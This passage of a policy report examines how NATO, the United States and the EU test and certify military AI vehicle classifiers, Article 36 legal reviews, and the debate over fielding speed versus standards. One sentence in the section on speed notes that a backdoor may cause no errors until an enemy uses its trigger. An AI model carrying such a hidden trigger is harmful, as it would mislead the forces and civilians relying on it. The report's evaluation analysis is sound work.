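Allies could check whether their national tests are equally hard by sending every country the same unclassified reference model to test. If it scored 92% on Ally A's test and 78% on Ally B's, Ally B's test would probably be harder. A score of 85% for Ally B's own model might then be more impressive than 94% for Ally A's, because it beats the reference model by seven points instead of two. This would work best if the reference model had not been trained on either country's images.

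### NATO's review board

NATO defence ministers endorsed the creation of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. The board met for the first time on 7 February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO expected to complete the standard by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of this work but not its completion.

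The board's powers would be limited even if the standard were ready. The board's founding text requires NATO's own bodies to comply with the standard once it exists, but lets member states choose whether to use it. It describes the board as a forum and gives it no power to test a national model or keep one out of an operation. Project leaders in NATO's own bodies assess themselves against the alliance's principles for responsible use.

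The planned standard is also a process standard, which covers how people develop and manage a system. Good processes make failures less likely, but a developer could follow every step and still produce a classifier that mistakes launchers for trucks in snow. A commander would also need a performance standard with error rates for stated conditions.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 moves towards common evaluation by planning an alliance-wide network for testing AI, using centres linked to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. DIANA's network had 182 test centres in March 2024, though some may lack the staff or data to test vehicle classifiers. A NATO range in Latvia began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026.

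### Testing in the United States and the European Union

The United States has better tools than NATO but has reduced some of its oversight. CDAO funds the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, describes JATIC as a suite of compatible software tools for testing AI models, including image classifiers. Such tools make tests easier to repeat, but testers still have to supply suitable images and decide what counts as a pass. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (USD(R&E)), describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging.

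Section 1533 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a team to write a common framework of performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for AI models across the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists the deadline as June 2027. Allies could copy the framework, but it will apply only to the Pentagon.

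In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests of US weapons to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee 173 programmes. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not measure the effect on AI specifically, but classifiers require unusual expertise to test, so they may be especially affected by the loss of staff.

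The main EU document is *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from a European Defence Agency working group. EU defence ministries approved it on 9 December 2024, according to a contributor's entry for the paper. An annex sets out ten steps for developing a military AI system, with a review and testing period after each phase. The white paper is guidance, so a defence ministry could endorse it and still buy a model that had not gone through the ten steps.

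Many governments belong to both NATO and the EU, so they could face two sets of advice. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between the two organisations' work. If both accepted the same test results, a developer could test a model once for both.

### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers reviewing a weapon that uses a classifier need to know more than the classifier's overall accuracy, including how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one at the threshold a force intends to set and in the surroundings where that force intends to use the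 weapon.

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends designing tests so that they can support legal reviews. It also recommends testing before every deployment to a different environment and for every software update. If retraining changes which vehicles a weapon selects, the original legal review relied on evidence about a different version. A new training set therefore probably needs a new legal review, though a small correction to the display may not.

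A state may not conduct a legal review of decision-support software because it may not regard software that only ranks information as a weapon. A common test could still record how often such software mislabels civilian vehicles. Allies have different treaty duties, so each government would reach its own legal conclusion, but their lawyers would be working from the same evidence.

### Standards first or faster fielding

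The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, makes the clearest case for speed. Its AI strategy of 9 January states that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also sets a target of having commercial developers' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which affects the language models in Maven more than it affects vehicle classifiers trained on military images.

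Testing can keep a less accurate model in use for longer. If an old classifier makes 20 errors a day and an update would make 10, each month of testing causes about 300 avoidable errors. Even if one update in ten were faulty, fielding updates immediately would produce fewer errors on average unless the faulty ones made more than 110 a day (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20). Field use also shows how a model performs against a real enemy that changes its camouflage, which a fixed test set may not.

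NATO's record supports the complaint about slow standards. Almost four years after the review board began its certification work, the alliance's timeline shows no finished standard, so members that waited for the certificate would have fielded nothing. By contrast, the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025 allows at most 24 months to bring a new product into service.

But the calculation treats all errors as equal and assumes people notice them. Engineers can withdraw a faulty update within hours, but nobody can reverse a strike on a school. A backdoor may cause no errors until an enemy uses the trigger, and a fault in a shared model would affect every ally at once. Under its strategy, the Pentagon also plans to judge AI projects mainly by how much people use them and their effect on missions. Usage is a poor measure of accuracy because analysts can rely on a system every day without learning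 how many of its labels are wrong.

Those who want standards first also argue that rules become harder to agree on later. Lynch has urged allies to build common policies before their systems develop in incompatible ways, according to Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* goes further and recommends "caution, pause, and review" until states have more experience with military AI. Applied strictly, that advice would also keep older, possibly worse models in service.

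ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) describes a growing transatlantic divide in which the United States prioritises speed and Europe prioritises safe, transparent and accountable integration. But a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 that demands faster adoption also calls for standardised test methods and an AI test range, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift away from caution, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets it as a shift towards caution. Much will depend on whether the Pentagon gives its testers enough staff and authority to apply the new methods.

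Testing an updated vehicle classifier on a common set of images need not delay its fielding much. At a tenth of a second per image, a model can process 3,000 test images in five minutes. Collecting and labelling the images takes much longer, but allies can do that before an update arrives. An alliance with a standing test set could therefore retest every new version on the day of its release, which would make fielding faster and safer. Adversarial tests and legal reviews would still take weeks.

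During those weeks, a force could run the new version alongside the old one and have an analyst check any vehicle that the two versions label differently. It could also use the new labels to decide where a drone should look next, but not yet to select targets. The software would have to attach the version number and test status to every report so that an ally didn't mistake a provisional label for a tested one.
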